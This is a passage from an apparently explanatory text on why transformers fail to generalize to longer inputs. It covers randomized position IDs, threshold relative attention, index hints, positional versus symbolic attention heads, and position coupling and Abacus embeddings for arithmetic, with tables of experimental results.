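If untrained positions cause the failures, one remedy is to train them without using longer inputs. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, do this by giving short inputs large position IDs:

1. Choose a maximum ID, L, well above the longest input expected at test time.
2. At each training step, draw an input length n from the training range.
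3. Draw n different IDs at random from 1 to L.
4. Sort them and assign them to the tokens in order.
5. At test time, draw and sort IDs for the longer input in the same way.

Suppose L is 20 and the training input is 1 0 1 0. In one training step the four bits might get the IDs 3, 8, 9 and 17, and in the next they might get 2, 5, 14 and 19. A test input of ten bits might then get 1, 3, 4, 7, 8, 11, 13, 16, 18 and 20. All these IDs and large differences between IDs can occur in training, even though every training input is shorter than ten bits.

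Ruoss and colleagues trained 6,000 models on 15 tasks, using inputs of up to 40 tokens and a maximum ID of 2,048. They tested the models on inputs of 41 to 500 tokens. Randomization raised accuracy by 12.0 percentage points on average and by up to 43.5 points on a single task. The table shows some results for a relative encoding, which uses the distances between IDs. Each figure comes from the best of 30 training runs, and guessing would score 50% on every task.

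| Task | Standard IDs | Randomized IDs |
|---|---|---|
| Find the missing symbol in a doubled string | 54.0% | 100.0% |
| Reverse a string | 58.3% | 95.1% |
| Duplicate a string | 51.7% | 75.1% |
| Binary addition | 54.3% | 64.5% |
| Parity | 51.8% | 52.2% |
| Binary multiplication | 52.2% | 50.1% |

The first two rows are strong evidence for the positional explanation, because changing only the IDs turned near-total failure into success or near-success. On the missing-symbol task, a model with randomized IDs also passed 90% accuracy about 35 times faster than a model trained on long inputs of up to 500 tokens.

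The method requires choosing a maximum length in advance. Shimizu and colleagues avoid this by drawing fractional positions between 0 and 1 during training and spacing the test tokens evenly over the same range. Tokens in a longer input are closer together but stay within the range. On copying, exact match was roughly 80% at twice the training length, but performance declined as inputs grew longer. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) applies random position IDs to large language models. It combines them with YaRN, a method for stretching RoPE to longer contexts, and gradually widens the range of IDs during fine-tuning.

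### What remains when no position is new

Unseen positions seem to be only part of the cause, because training on every position improves length generalization without fully fixing it. Liu and colleagues tried a simple form of this on parity without a scratchpad, adding a random number between 0 and 400 to all the position IDs in a batch of training strings. Training then covered every ID that the test strings would use, and length generalization improved considerably but was still imperfect. Removing the positional encoding had a similar effect.

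But a shift changes all IDs equally, so the distances between tokens stay the same. A 40-bit string never contains two bits more than 39 places apart, wherever its IDs begin. The experiment therefore rules out unfamiliar IDs as the whole cause, but unfamiliar distances could still contribute. The randomized IDs of Ruoss and colleagues expose the model to both the larger IDs and the larger distances during training, and accuracy on parity still stayed near chance.

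Ruoss and colleagues' parity result is limited because the models wrote no steps and the scores cover only lengths above 40, so they don't show how well the models had learned parity on short strings. A model can in principle solve parity by counting, without positional information. Ruoss and colleagues also tested a network with no positional encoding or mask, so no position could be unfamiliar to it, and it scored 51.9%.

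A second test by Liu and colleagues kept the length at 40 bits and changed only the share of ones, which had averaged half in training. Accuracy fell as the share moved away from half, even though no position was new. It was also lower for totals of ones that had been rare in training, another sign that the model was counting. With the interleaved scratchpad and the recency bias, accuracy stayed perfect.

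One drawback of randomized IDs is that they obscure the exact distance between tokens. When the gaps between IDs vary, two tokens whose IDs differ by 8 may be neighbours in one string and five places apart in another. The IDs still give the order of the tokens, but an attention head can't use the difference in IDs alone to find the token exactly seven places back. This may partly explain why randomization helped less with duplicating a string, where each output symbol must be copied from one exact position.

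In *TRA*, Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) found limits of this kind in models that write their output token by token. They trained small transformers to copy strings of up to 50 symbols drawn from an alphabet of ten. The table shows the models' exact-match accuracy on longer strings.

| Method | 50–100 symbols | 100–200 | 200–300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
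| RoPE | 4.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| NoPE | 12.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Randomized absolute | 27.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Forgetting Transformer | 97.7% | 66.0% | 3.5% |
| Threshold relative attention | 100.0% | 99.9% | 98.2% |

Randomization raised the score of absolute encodings from zero to 27.0% on the shorter test strings, but no copy was fully correct above 100 symbols. On a related task, which required finding the symbol that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, randomized IDs averaged 45.4% on strings of 50–100 symbols, with a standard deviation of 44 points across training runs. Scores again fell to zero on longer strings.

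### A conflict between content and position

Opper and colleagues attribute these failures to how attention combines content with position. In a relative encoding such as T5's, the model adds a content score and a positional score before the softmax. A large positional score can therefore raise the weight of an irrelevant token, and a large content score can override a preference for the most recent token. The softmax also gives every token a nonzero weight, so the weights of many irrelevant tokens can add up.

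The flip-flop task shows why a model needs information about both content and position. The input is a series of instructions to write, ignore or read, each followed by a bit. In "write 1, ignore 0, ignore 1, read", the answer is 1, the bit after the most recent write. The model has to select the write instructions by content and then choose the latest of them by position. The ignore instructions in between don't change the answer, but each one puts it farther from the read instruction.

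Threshold relative attention (TRA) first removes every token whose content score is zero or below. It then counts distances only among the remaining tokens, so the latest relevant token is at distance 1 however many irrelevant ones follow it. A learned factor between 0 and 1, raised to the power of the distance, makes older tokens count for less.

Opper and colleagues tested models on the flip-flop task, varying how often the ignore instruction occurred. All models had perfect accuracy on the mix of instructions used in training. When 98% of instructions were "ignore", accuracy fell to 72.8% with RoPE and 86.9% with randomized IDs. When only 10% were, accuracy stayed perfect with RoPE but fell to 12.6% with randomized IDs and 0.15% with NoPE. TRA had perfect accuracy in both tests.

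These results are good evidence that new positions are not the only problem. The evidence for a conflict between content and position is more indirect, because TRA changes two things together. The Forgetting Transformer learns how quickly to discount older tokens, but it has neither change, since it counts ordinary distances and has no threshold. Its lower copying scores show that the two changes help together, but not how much each contributes. TRA also builds in a preference for recent tokens, which suits flip-flop. In a variant where the model had to find the symbol after the first occurrence of a trigger, TRA scored 95.6%, below RoPE's 99.3%.

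### When the distance to the operand grows

In *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, Han, Chai and Wang (2026) ask which lookups a single head can carry over to longer inputs using position alone. They fit one head's positional scores to a task at length 20, without training a transformer. They then extend the same scores to a longer input and measure α, the share of new positions whose highest score is on the right token.

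For a relative encoding, the positional score is a function κ(i − j) of the distance. If κ is highest at a single distance c, the head attends to the token c places back at every position far enough into the input. For a task that always needs the previous token, c = 1 is right at all lengths. Copying requires a distance of half the total length, so a head with c = 7 can't copy a ten-symbol string, which requires a distance of ten.

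A transformer with learned absolute encodings can still look up a fixed position, such as the first token, from positions never seen in training, but it can't look up the previous token. Relative encodings have the opposite pattern. Neither kind lets the model look up a token at a distance that grows with the input, which the parity scratchpad requires.

The theory also distinguishes the solutions an encoding allows from those that training reaches. With sinusoidal encoding, some setting of the weights locates the previous token at every length, but fitting at length 20 does not produce that setting. With the fitted weights, α was 0.45 at length 60 and 0.34 at length 128.

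Han and colleagues tested these predictions on small trained transformers, using five encodings, seven lookup tasks and test lengths of 30 to 80. In models with one layer and one head, 6 of the 35 combinations of encoding and task generalized, and α separated all 6 from the other 29. A simple rule that matches relative encodings to fixed distances and absolute encodings to fixed positions predicted the results about as well, so the theory's main contribution is to explain a known pattern.

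None of the one-head models reached 80% accuracy on copying at the training lengths. They had failed to learn the lookup, so their copying results don't show that a learned lookup fails on longer inputs. A head with one preferred distance can't fit training strings of several lengths, so a model that copies such strings correctly must use something more than a fixed distance.

Larger models have more options. Using two layers and four heads raised ALiBi's accuracy at finding the previous token from 18% to 100% at length 60, although α for a single head is zero. The two-layer circuit that Cabannes and colleagues found can also adjust its lookup distance to the input, but on inputs longer than any in training, it must compute with position codes it has never used. The larger model raised RoPE's copying accuracy only from 10% to 14%. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) likewise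 reports that standard encodings do not extrapolate reliably when models trained on binary strings of up to 100 symbols copy longer ones. A two-dimensional version of RoPE did much better.

Han and colleagues' theory covers only position, so it does not apply to addition, sorting or other tasks where the target depends on what the tokens are. They point out that even one layer can copy if one head finds a reference point and another matches content.

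## Finding the right token by position or by label: index hints

Better positional encodings can help a model find an operand. So can changing the text so that the model no longer needs the operand's position. If a model trained on the changed text handles longer inputs, the obstacle was probably operand lookup and not the state update. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this explanation on parity.

### Parity without a search

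They fine-tuned three small pretrained language models on strings of 10 to 20 bits and tested them on strings of up to 60 bits. BLOOMZ (560 million parameters) uses ALiBi positional encodings, Pythia (410 million) uses RoPE, and OPT (350 million) uses learned absolute positions. With the standard scratchpad, which lists the running parities after the whole input, BLOOMZ did barely better on longer strings than with no scratchpad.

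The researchers then alternated bits and parities. The software running the model added one input bit to the text, the model wrote the new parity, and the software added the next bit. Both formats need the same XORs in the same order, but in this one, as in Liu and colleagues' layout, the model never has to search for its operand. Accuracy was now perfect up to 60 bits, and the other two models gave similar results.

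Liu and colleagues needed a recency bias to make this layout work. BLOOMZ has one because it uses ALiBi. Pythia and OPT do not use ALiBi, but pretraining on ordinary text, where nearby words usually matter most, may have given them a similar bias.

To see where the lookup breaks down, Ebrahimi and colleagues gave a 40-bit string to a model trained on strings of 10 to 20 bits and estimated how strongly each earlier token influenced each output. If the model works correctly, a plot of these influences has two diagonal lines, one for the current bits and one for the latest parities. With the standard scratchpad, the line for the current bits was visible up to the 20th output, but the pattern became scrambled immediately afterward.

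Anil and colleagues' models, by contrast, already made mistakes in the early steps, as we would expect if a model finds its operands by distance. The model in the plot seems instead to have counted bits from the start of the string, using a method that worked only up to 20. The plot covers a single string, but it suggests that models can learn different kinds of lookup by position, which fail in different ways.

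### Random labels, and four kinds that failed

In a second experiment, the researchers kept the standard scratchpad but put a label before every bit and parity. For each problem, they drew new labels at random, without repeats, from a large pool of English words and word fragments. The bits 1 0 1 might become "moss 1 fork 0 lamp 1", followed by the scratchpad "moss 1 fork 1 lamp 0". To write the last parity, the model can search for the earlier "lamp" and read the bit beside it, instead of finding that bit by its position.

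With the labels, the model was perfectly accurate on strings of up to 60 bits, and the diagonal lines now continued past the 20th output. The results were almost the same whether the model wrote the labels in the scratchpad or the software inserted them.

Labels might help for reasons other than matching. For example, the extra tokens could let the model do more computation, or different labels could help it tell identical bits apart. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested four other kinds of label, all of which failed on longer strings.

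| Labels | Bits 1 0 1 and their parities | What the failure rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | # 1 # 0 # 1, then # 1 # 1 # 0 | That extra tokens are enough |
| Non-aligned | moss 1 fork 0 lamp 1, then reed 1 coin 1 sail 0 | That making each bit distinct is enough |
| Cyclic | red 1 green 0 yellow 1, then red 1 green 1 yellow 0 | That matching labels are enough even if they repeat |
| Numeric | 1 b 2 a 3 b, then 1 b 2 b 3 a | That any unique, matching labels are enough |

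The cyclic labels were ten colour names that repeated every ten bits, so a string of 60 bits had six bits labelled "red". In the numeric version, the letters a and b replaced 0 and 1 to avoid confusion with the labels.

The numeric labels are unique and they match, so their failure needs a separate explanation. A model trained on up to 20 bits has never had to use the label 21. In effect, the numbers are a written version of absolute positional encoding and have the same weakness. They also mark the same place in every problem, so the model can learn a separate rule for each number instead of a general rule for matching. The experiment doesn't show which of these two problems contributes more to the failure.

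When the researchers labelled only every second or third bit, the models did almost as well, but the benefit shrank once the labels were more than five bits apart. The models could evidently count a few tokens onward from a label, so lookup by position works over short distances. In another test, a model trained with words as labels had to use whole numbers instead. Its accuracy fell, so it had not learned a fully general rule for finding the same token again.

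Matching labels also helped on addition, with training on numbers of 5 to 10 digits and testing on numbers of up to 14 digits. Digits with the same place value shared a label. Padding the shorter number with zeros made the task even easier, because every label then occurred in both numbers.

### Earlier uses of visible markers

Two earlier studies had put position markers into the text. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021), Nogueira, Jiang and Lin wrote each digit's power of ten beside it, so that 832 became 8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0. After fine-tuning on 1,000 addition examples, a T5 model with 220 million parameters scored zero on five-digit sums in ordinary notation. With spaces between the digits, its accuracy fell to zero at 15 digits, but with the powers of ten it was close to 100% at that length.

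With ten million training examples, nearly every format exceeded 99.9% accuracy on 30-digit sums, so the markers mainly reduced the amount of training needed. They were less reliable on numbers longer than those in training. After training on up to 50 digits, a model with 3 billion parameters added 60-digit numbers with 98.8% accuracy, while one with 770 million reached 44.2%. After training on up to 15 digits, models of both sizes scored zero on 20-digit numbers.

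Nogueira and colleagues describe a model trained on up to 30 digits that had to write a 61-digit answer, starting with the largest place value. It wrote the markers correctly from 10e60 down to 10e38, then skipped ten digits and resumed at 10e27, which was within the range of markers it had used in training. From there it continued without a gap and stopped correctly at 10e0. Like the numbers in the parity experiment, a power of ten always marks the same place, so longer inputs require markers the model did not see in training.

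Bueno, Gemmell and colleagues (2022), in *Induced Natural Language Rationales and Interleaved Markup Tokens Enable Extrapolation*, used markers in prompts for GPT-3 without further training. In their main test, SCAN, a model translates commands into actions. For "jump twice and walk twice", the marked answer is JUMP 1 JUMP 2 || WALK 1 WALK 2. The prompt contained nine solved examples with up to 22 actions, and the test problems required 24 to 48.

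GPT-3 solved 2.5% of the problems with an explanation of the steps but no markers, 22.5% with markers but no explanation, and 95.2% with both. Without markers, the model could write a correct explanation and then get stuck repeating the same action. A count beside each action shows how much of the sequence is done, which helps the model keep its place and stop. But these markers count repetitions and don't link an output token to its operand.

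### Index hints, token by token

Zhou and colleagues introduced index hints in 2023 to supply that link. For 54 + 37 = 91, the text is

a5 b4 + a3 b7 > b1 a9

The label a marks the tens and b marks the units. The answer is reversed, with the units first. After ">", a model can produce each token as follows.

| Token | How the model can find it |
|---|---|
| b | It is the last label in the question |
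| 1 | The digits beside b are 4 and 7, which add up to 11, so the model writes 1 |
| a | It is the label before b |
| 9 | The digits beside a are 5 and 3, which add up to 8, and the carry makes 9 |
| end | a is the first label in the question, so no digits are left |

The text doesn't contain the carry, but the model can work it out from the previous step. If the two digits in that step add up to more than 9, there is a carry. If they add up to exactly 9, there is a carry only if the digit written was 0, which means a carry came in from the right. Otherwise there is no carry.

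Induction heads, a mechanism researchers often find in trained transformers, suit this lookup. An induction head searches for an earlier copy of the current token and fetches the token that followed it. The label b occurs twice in the question, so the model needs the digits that follow both copies. Zhou and colleagues wrote a program for this in RASP-L, a small language that models what transformers can learn to do at all lengths. While reading the second number, the program matches its labels with those of the first and adds the digits in pairs. It then needs only one lookup for each digit of the answer. The program proves that such a method exists, but trained models may not use it.

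For parity, the researchers combined hints with a new scratchpad. It uses + for even and − for odd, and for the bits 0 0 1 1 0 the text is

a0 b0 c1 d1 e0 > + c − d +

| Token | How the model can find it |
|---|---|
| + | Zero ones so far is an even number |
| c | It is the label of the first 1 |
| − | Another 1 turns even into odd |
| d | It is the label of the next 1 after c |
| + | Another 1 turns odd into even |
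| end | There is no 1 after d, so the last sign is the answer |

This format also differs from the standard scratchpad in ways other than the hints. The model now skips the zeros, so it takes as many steps as there are ones. The state update is also simpler, because the sign flips at every step. But the model has to search for the next 1 after a given label, which requires using both content and order. So if this format generalizes, the hints may be only part of the reason.

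### Hints repair the lookup but not every update

Zhou and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch, with learned absolute positions, and usually ran each experiment 20 times. Without hints, the models performed at chance on addition and parity when inputs were only five tokens longer than those in training.

With hints, models trained on shorter numbers could add randomly chosen 50-digit numbers, whether they wrote the answer forward or reversed. The paper calls such numbers "easy" because they rarely produce long chains of carries. An incoming carry travels past a pair of digits only if the pair adds up to exactly 9, which happens one time in ten, so it passes five pairs in a row only once in 100,000 cases.

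The "hard" sums had the longest possible chain of carries. In 381 + 619 = 1000, for example, the carry from the units changes all the other digits of the answer. On hard 50-digit sums, most models using reversed format reached perfect accuracy once the training numbers had more than 40 digits. Models using forward format did not generalize at all.

The labels were the same in both formats, so operand lookup can't explain the difference. In reversed format, each digit depends only on two operand digits and the previous step, but in forward format the model has to determine the carry from all the digits to the right before it writes the first digit. A model that checks only the next few digits will be right on almost every random sum, so training on random sums does little to correct this shortcut.

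When the researchers then changed the training data so that carry chains of every length were equally common, forward models generalized to hard sums as well. Hints had made the right digits available, but training only on random sums had not taught the forward models a carry rule that worked for long chains.

On parity, some models trained on up to 30 bits were perfect at 50 bits, and all models trained on up to 40 bits were. On both tasks, models generalized less well with RoPE than with learned positions, so the positional encoding still matters when hints are used.

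### Why labels failed from scratch in one study and worked in another

The two studies seem to conflict on whether a model needs pretraining to use labels. When Ebrahimi and colleagues trained BLOOMZ from random initial weights, their labels did not help, even though they trained for twice as many epochs as in fine-tuning. They suggest that to use a label, a model must be able to search the whole text for the matching label and then move to the token beside it. They think the second ability may carry over to longer inputs only in models pretrained on language. But the models Zhou and colleagues trained used hints successfully without pretraining.

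One difference is how the researchers chose the labels. The first study drew words from a large pool with no order, so each word occurred rarely and any other could follow it. The model therefore had to look up each next label in the input. Index hints are consecutive symbols from an ordered list, so a model can learn once that b comes after a, and it sees each symbol often. *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first hint in each training problem was chosen at random from the list. The random start also explains how ordered hints can work when numeric labels fail. The numbers always started at 1, so longer strings needed numbers the model had not seen in training, while a random start gives a model practice with symbols from the whole list.

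The tests also differed in difficulty. BLOOMZ had to generalize from 20 bits to 60, three times its training length, while the models with hints only had to generalize from 30 or 40 bits to 50. The training strings for the models with hints also started at 1 bit, while BLOOMZ was trained on no strings shorter than 10 bits. Variety in length may matter, since Zhou and colleagues found no length generalization on a counting task when all training examples had the same length.

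Training settings may matter even more. Zhou and colleagues filled each training text with several problems and shifted its position at random, which trained every position and encouraged the model to treat them alike. Their learning rate for parity started at 0.001 and fell to 0.000001. Ebrahimi and colleagues give only 0.000001 for parity and mention no higher rate for training from scratch. That rate suits small changes to a pretrained model, but a network with random weights may learn very little from it. Anil and colleagues had found that larger learning rates usually gave better results on long parity strings.

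The failure from scratch is therefore weak evidence that labels depend on language pretraining. A better test would train models on random words with the settings that worked for index hints, but neither study includes that test.

### From 40 digits to 100, with luck

Index hints also double the length of the text, which can require up to four times as much training time and memory, as Cho and colleagues point out. The model has to write the labels correctly as well as the digits. When Cho and colleagues reimplemented the method and trained models on sums of up to 30 digits, the models did not generalize beyond 50 digits and failed completely at 70 or more. The basic format assumes two whole numbers of equal length, but *The Imitation Game* (2025) adapts it to decimals by labelling digits according to their place before or after the decimal point.

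A separate team, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), extended the range much further in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*. They trained a 25-million-parameter transformer on sums of up to 40 digits, combining index hints and reversed format with FIRE and randomized positions. Each problem used a run of consecutive hints from a list of 102 symbols. The best model exceeded 98% exact match on 100-digit sums.

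Index hints were essential to this result, even though FIRE and randomized positions already deal with unfamiliar positions. Without hints, none of the encodings tested generalized to longer sums, and models with FIRE or NoPE did poorly even on 40-digit sums, within their training range.

The errors support the lookup explanation. Models trained without hints on up to 10 digits often got 11-digit sums wrong by adding the neighbors of the correct digits. The researchers then put the two digits of each pair side by side, so the model no longer had to bring them together from two separate numbers. It still had to find the right pair for each digit of the answer, and it now wrote results one place away from where they belonged.

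The figure of 98% comes from the best of ten training runs, which had the same data in the same order and differed only in their random initial weights. All ten had training losses close to zero and were perfect at the training lengths, but their accuracy at 100 digits varied widely between runs and rose and fell during training. In another experiment, the researchers combined three sets of initial weights with five orders of the training data. The order alone could change the result considerably, although some initial weights did well with almost any order.

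Larger models did not solve the problem. With FIRE, a model with 268 million parameters did worse at 100 digits than one with 5 million, which reached 80%. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to keep a network from overfitting its training data, didn't make the results reliable either. Longer training examples helped more:

| Longest sums in training | Longest sums the models could handle |
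|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 digits |
| 20 digits | 25 digits |
| 30 digits | 45 digits |
| 40 digits | 100 digits |

In these results, some transformers learned addition in a form that extends to longer numbers, which weakens any claim that they can't. In the better runs, more than 90% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, and Zhou, Alon and colleagues found no systematic pattern in the errors. Models with other encodings often could not find where the sum began or ended, and stopped too early.

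The errors were about equally common with and without carries, so the researchers conclude that carries are not a major obstacle. But they used random numbers, in which long chains of carries are rare. Their result therefore doesn't conflict with the failures on hard sums that Zhou, Bradley and colleagues had found a few months earlier.

### Positional and symbolic heads

In experiments with labels, models do better when they can match content, but adding labels changes the text as well as how the model finds tokens. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026) compares lookup by position with lookup by content on tasks with the same structure.

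In the number task, the input is a row of letters followed by a row of numbers. The last number is how many places the model jumps back. If it lands on another number, it jumps again, until it reaches a letter, which is the answer. In the letter task, each token is a pair of symbols, and the second symbol matches the first symbol of an earlier pair. From "GD", for example, the model goes to the pair that starts with D. It continues until it reaches a pair that ends in a number.

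Both tasks take one to four jumps and use sequences of 17 tokens, with vocabularies of similar size. The researchers trained a transformer from scratch on each task, with 12 layers, RoPE and one attention head per layer. The models wrote no intermediate steps, so they had to make all the jumps in a single pass through the layers.

To classify a head, the researchers swap two earlier tokens and measure how its attention changes. Suppose the head gives 90% of its attention to one place and 10% to another. If the two places keep these shares after the swap, the head is positional. If the shares move with the tokens, it is symbolic. Let v be the pair of attention weights before the swap, v′ the pair at the same places afterwards, and ṽ the original pair in reverse order. The scores are

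positional score = Σ α cos(v′, v)

symbolic score = Σ α cos(v′, ṽ)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two pairs have the same proportions. The sum runs over many swaps. The weights α add up to 1 and are larger for swaps that involve a large difference in attention. In the example, a purely positional head has v = v′ = (0.9, 0.1) and ṽ = (0.1, 0.9), so it scores 1 on the positional scale and 0.22 on the symbolic one. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores high on both, as all heads did at the start of training.

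Accuracy reached its maximum only after heads had become clearly positional or symbolic. The letter task needed only symbolic heads. In the number task, positional heads made the jumps and symbolic heads passed the result to the final layer. The number model learned one-jump problems first, then those with two, three and four jumps as more positional heads formed, while the letter model learned all four kinds at nearly the same time.

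Urrutia and colleagues explain why positional heads should have more trouble with long inputs. They construct one head of each kind using a single RoPE angle, θ, and define the discrepancy as the largest gap that a head can achieve between its highest and second-highest attention scores. For n tokens, they prove these limits:

- positional head: at most 2π²/n², and never more than 1 − cos θ
- symbolic head: at most 1 − cos(ω − nθ), where ω is 2π divided by the number of letters

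The positional head distinguishes places by their angles on a circle. With more places, some angles must lie closer together, so the highest score stands out by a smaller margin. The symbolic head spreads the letters around the circle instead, and a longer input doesn't add letters. Position disturbs this arrangement only slowly if θ is small. With angles taken from the researchers' trained models, the limit on the margin falls from 0.068 at 17 tokens to 0.002 at 100 for the positional head, but only from 0.26 to 0.13 for the symbolic head. A real model can combine several angles and heads, so these limits apply strictly only to the two constructions.

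The trained models behaved as the theory predicts. The researchers lengthened the inputs by adding unneeded tokens at the beginning, which left all the jumps unchanged. Accuracy on the letter task stayed above 90% up to 850 tokens, 50 times the length used in training. On the number task, the model barely generalized. Since these models had never seen ordinary language, pretraining can't be the only reason transformers handle content better than position.

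The researchers then gave one-jump versions of both tasks to three commercial models, GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, with reasoning modes switched off. The table shows the range across all three.

| Sequence length | Number task | Letter task |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | below 50% | above 88% |
| 100 | below 10% | above 65% |

The gap fits the theory, but the researchers measured only the models' answers, not their attention heads. Other causes, such as more practice with matching names than with counting places, could produce the same gap. The test also doesn't show how the models would do with a scratchpad. In principle, a model with one could number the tokens and then find the right token by its number, which would turn the number task into a lookup by content.

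## Giving matching digits the same position: position coupling and Abacus embeddings

Index hints mark matching digits with visible labels. In 2024, two groups independently moved this information into the position IDs. Matching digits get the same ID, so the model can pair them by ID much as it would pair them by label. Cho and colleagues call their method position coupling. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues presented the other method, Abacus embeddings, in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*.

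### How position coupling assigns IDs

For the sum 653 + 49 = 702, position coupling works as follows:

1. Pad the shorter number with zeros, which gives 653 + 049. Write the answer in reversed format, 207, and add a zero in case the sum has an extra digit, which gives 2070.
2. Draw a starting ID at random, here 6.
3. Number the digits of the first operand upward from the starting ID, and give the plus sign the next ID.
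4. Give the second operand and the equals sign the same IDs again.
5. Count down from there through the answer.

| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position ID | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The units 3, 9 and 2 share ID 8, the tens 5, 4 and 0 share ID 7, and the hundreds 6, 0 and 7 share ID 6. The network adds a learned vector for the ID to the digit's vector, so the input for each digit already includes its place value. With index hints, by contrast, the model first has to connect each label to the digit beside it.

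The starting ID changes between training problems. Cho and colleagues allowed IDs up to 202 in their main experiments. A three-digit sum uses five IDs, which might be 5 to 9 in one problem and 151 to 155 in another. Short sums therefore train the vectors used in a 200-digit sum. Randomized positions serve the same purpose but leave gaps of varying size between IDs. In position coupling, the IDs within a number stay consecutive, so a difference of one always means the next place.

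At test time, the software starts from a fixed ID and gives each new answer digit the ID one below the last.

### How Abacus embeddings differ

Abacus embeddings encode each digit's position, counted from the start of its number. This position matches place value only if every number begins with its units digit, so McLeish and colleagues reverse the operands as well as the answer. They don't pad with zeros.

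| Token | 3 | 5 | 6 | + | 9 | 4 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place in number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each place has its own learned vector. In training, the count starts at a random value between 1 and a maximum k, usually 100, which is the same for all numbers in a problem. At test time, it starts at 1.

The Abacus rule only requires software that can recognise digits, so it could run on any text that contains numbers, whereas position coupling needs a grouping designed for the task. But an Abacus embedding doesn't show which number a digit belongs to, and it gives words no position, so a model that needs this information has to get it elsewhere. McLeish and colleagues usually used no other positional encoding, but they also combined Abacus embeddings with RoPE and with FIRE. Models with either combination could add longer numbers than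 models with RoPE or FIRE alone. The researchers did not test the combinations on ordinary language.

### Addition far beyond the training lengths

McLeish and colleagues trained 16-layer transformers from scratch on 20 million sums of numbers with up to 20 digits. They tested every combination of operand lengths up to 100 digits and averaged the results of three training runs. With Abacus embeddings, a standard transformer reached 92.9% exact match on sums longer than those in training.

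Two changes to the network raised this figure to 99.1%. Input injection adds the original token vectors again before each layer, and it reduced the errors by up to half. Looping runs the same layers more than once. The best 16-layer design ran eight layers twice, so it needed 64 million parameters instead of 122 million. Input injection may help because it keeps the digits and their places available to later layers, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

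The range of random starts limits which positions are trained. With starts of up to 101 and numbers of up to 20 digits, the last trained position is 120. Five models trained this way all scored at least 95% on 120-digit sums, six times the training length. The highest positions are trained least often, since only a 20-digit number with the highest start reaches position 120. In a version trained on 40-digit numbers with starts of up to 175, the models had trouble using the last position vector, number 214.

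Cho and colleagues used much smaller networks, with one layer and four attention heads. They trained eight models for each range of lengths, combining two random seeds for the data with four for the network. The table shows the length up to which the median exact match stayed above 95%.

| Longest sums in training | Longest sums above 95% |
|---|---|
| 10 digits | 70 digits |
| 20 digits | 135 digits |
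| 30 digits | 200 digits (the longest tested) |
| 40 digits | 200 digits (the longest tested) |

In a separate experiment, a one-layer model trained on sums of up to 160 digits did well on sums of up to 500 digits. These results are also more consistent than those for index hints with FIRE, where the record of 100 digits came from the best of ten runs.

Cho and colleagues also trained models with ordinary consecutive IDs that started at a random number, as in position coupling. These models saw large IDs during training, but the IDs did not link matching digits, and the models generalized poorly. Training on large IDs alone therefore can't explain the success of position coupling.

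Models with one to five layers did about equally well. The median for six layers was slightly lower, although the best six-layer runs were nearly perfect up to 200 digits. The researchers suspect that deeper networks have more capacity to learn shortcuts. One-layer models were nearly perfect only with zero-padding and a reversed answer, but six-layer models did better than small ones without these aids.

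Both groups measured accuracy mainly on randomly drawn numbers, in which long chains of carries are rare. The scores therefore measure how well the models find the right digits more than how well they carry.

### Why one layer is enough

Cho and colleagues choose weights by hand to prove that a one-layer transformer with two attention heads and coupled positions can add very long numbers.

Each ID p gets a vector v_p with P entries, each +1 or −1. The dot product of v_p with itself is P, and with any other ID's vector it is at most P − 2, so attention can distinguish equal IDs from different ones. Since P entries allow 2^P different vectors, a small increase in P makes room for many more digits. Every token stores the vector for its own ID and the vector for the next ID.

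Suppose the model has written the first two digits of the reversed answer, 2 and 0, and now has to write 7. The latest token is the 0, which has ID 7.

1. The first head looks for tokens whose ID is one lower. It finds the hundreds, 6 and 0, which add up to 6.
2. The second head looks for tokens with the same ID. It finds the tens of the two operands, 5 and 4, and the answer digit 0.
3. The feed-forward network uses these three digits to work out the carry. If a and b are the operand digits and c is the answer digit, there is a carry exactly when a + b − c is 9 or 10. Here 5 + 4 − 0 = 9, so there is one.
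4. The network adds the carry to 6 and writes 7.

As with index hints, when the operand digits add up to 9, the model can tell from the written digit whether there is a carry, so it never has to follow a chain of carries back to its start.

Attention computes an average, but addition requires a sum, so the construction has each head also attend to the start mark, which counts as zero. In the first step, the head splits its attention equally among the start mark, the 6 and the 0, so multiplying the result by three gives the sum.

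The second head also determines when the network stops. The last answer digit has ID 5, which no operand digit shares, so the head finds no match and the network ends its output.

If d is the number of entries in a token's vector, the construction can add numbers of up to

2^⌊(d − 17)/2⌋ − 2

digits. With d = 37, this comes to 1,022 digits. The proof covers a very large range but not every length at once, because longer inputs need more IDs. They also need sharper attention. To keep the softmax errors small, the construction scales up the attention scores by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the input length. This is the dilution problem that Singh and colleagues measured, and here the designer corrects for it in advance.

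Training may not find such weights even though they exist, so Cho and colleagues trained a one-layer, two-head model on sums of up to five digits and averaged its attention over 10,000 six-digit sums. One head attended to the two digits needed for the sum and the other to the three digits needed for the carry, much as in the construction. This suggests that the model had learned to split the computation between its heads in a similar way, although the test went only one digit beyond training.

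A one-layer transformer without positional encoding can't do the task, because it can't distinguish between different orders of the same tokens. Cho and colleagues calculated that such a model could get at most 6.2% of three-digit sums and 0.13% of five-digit sums right.

### Tasks other than addition

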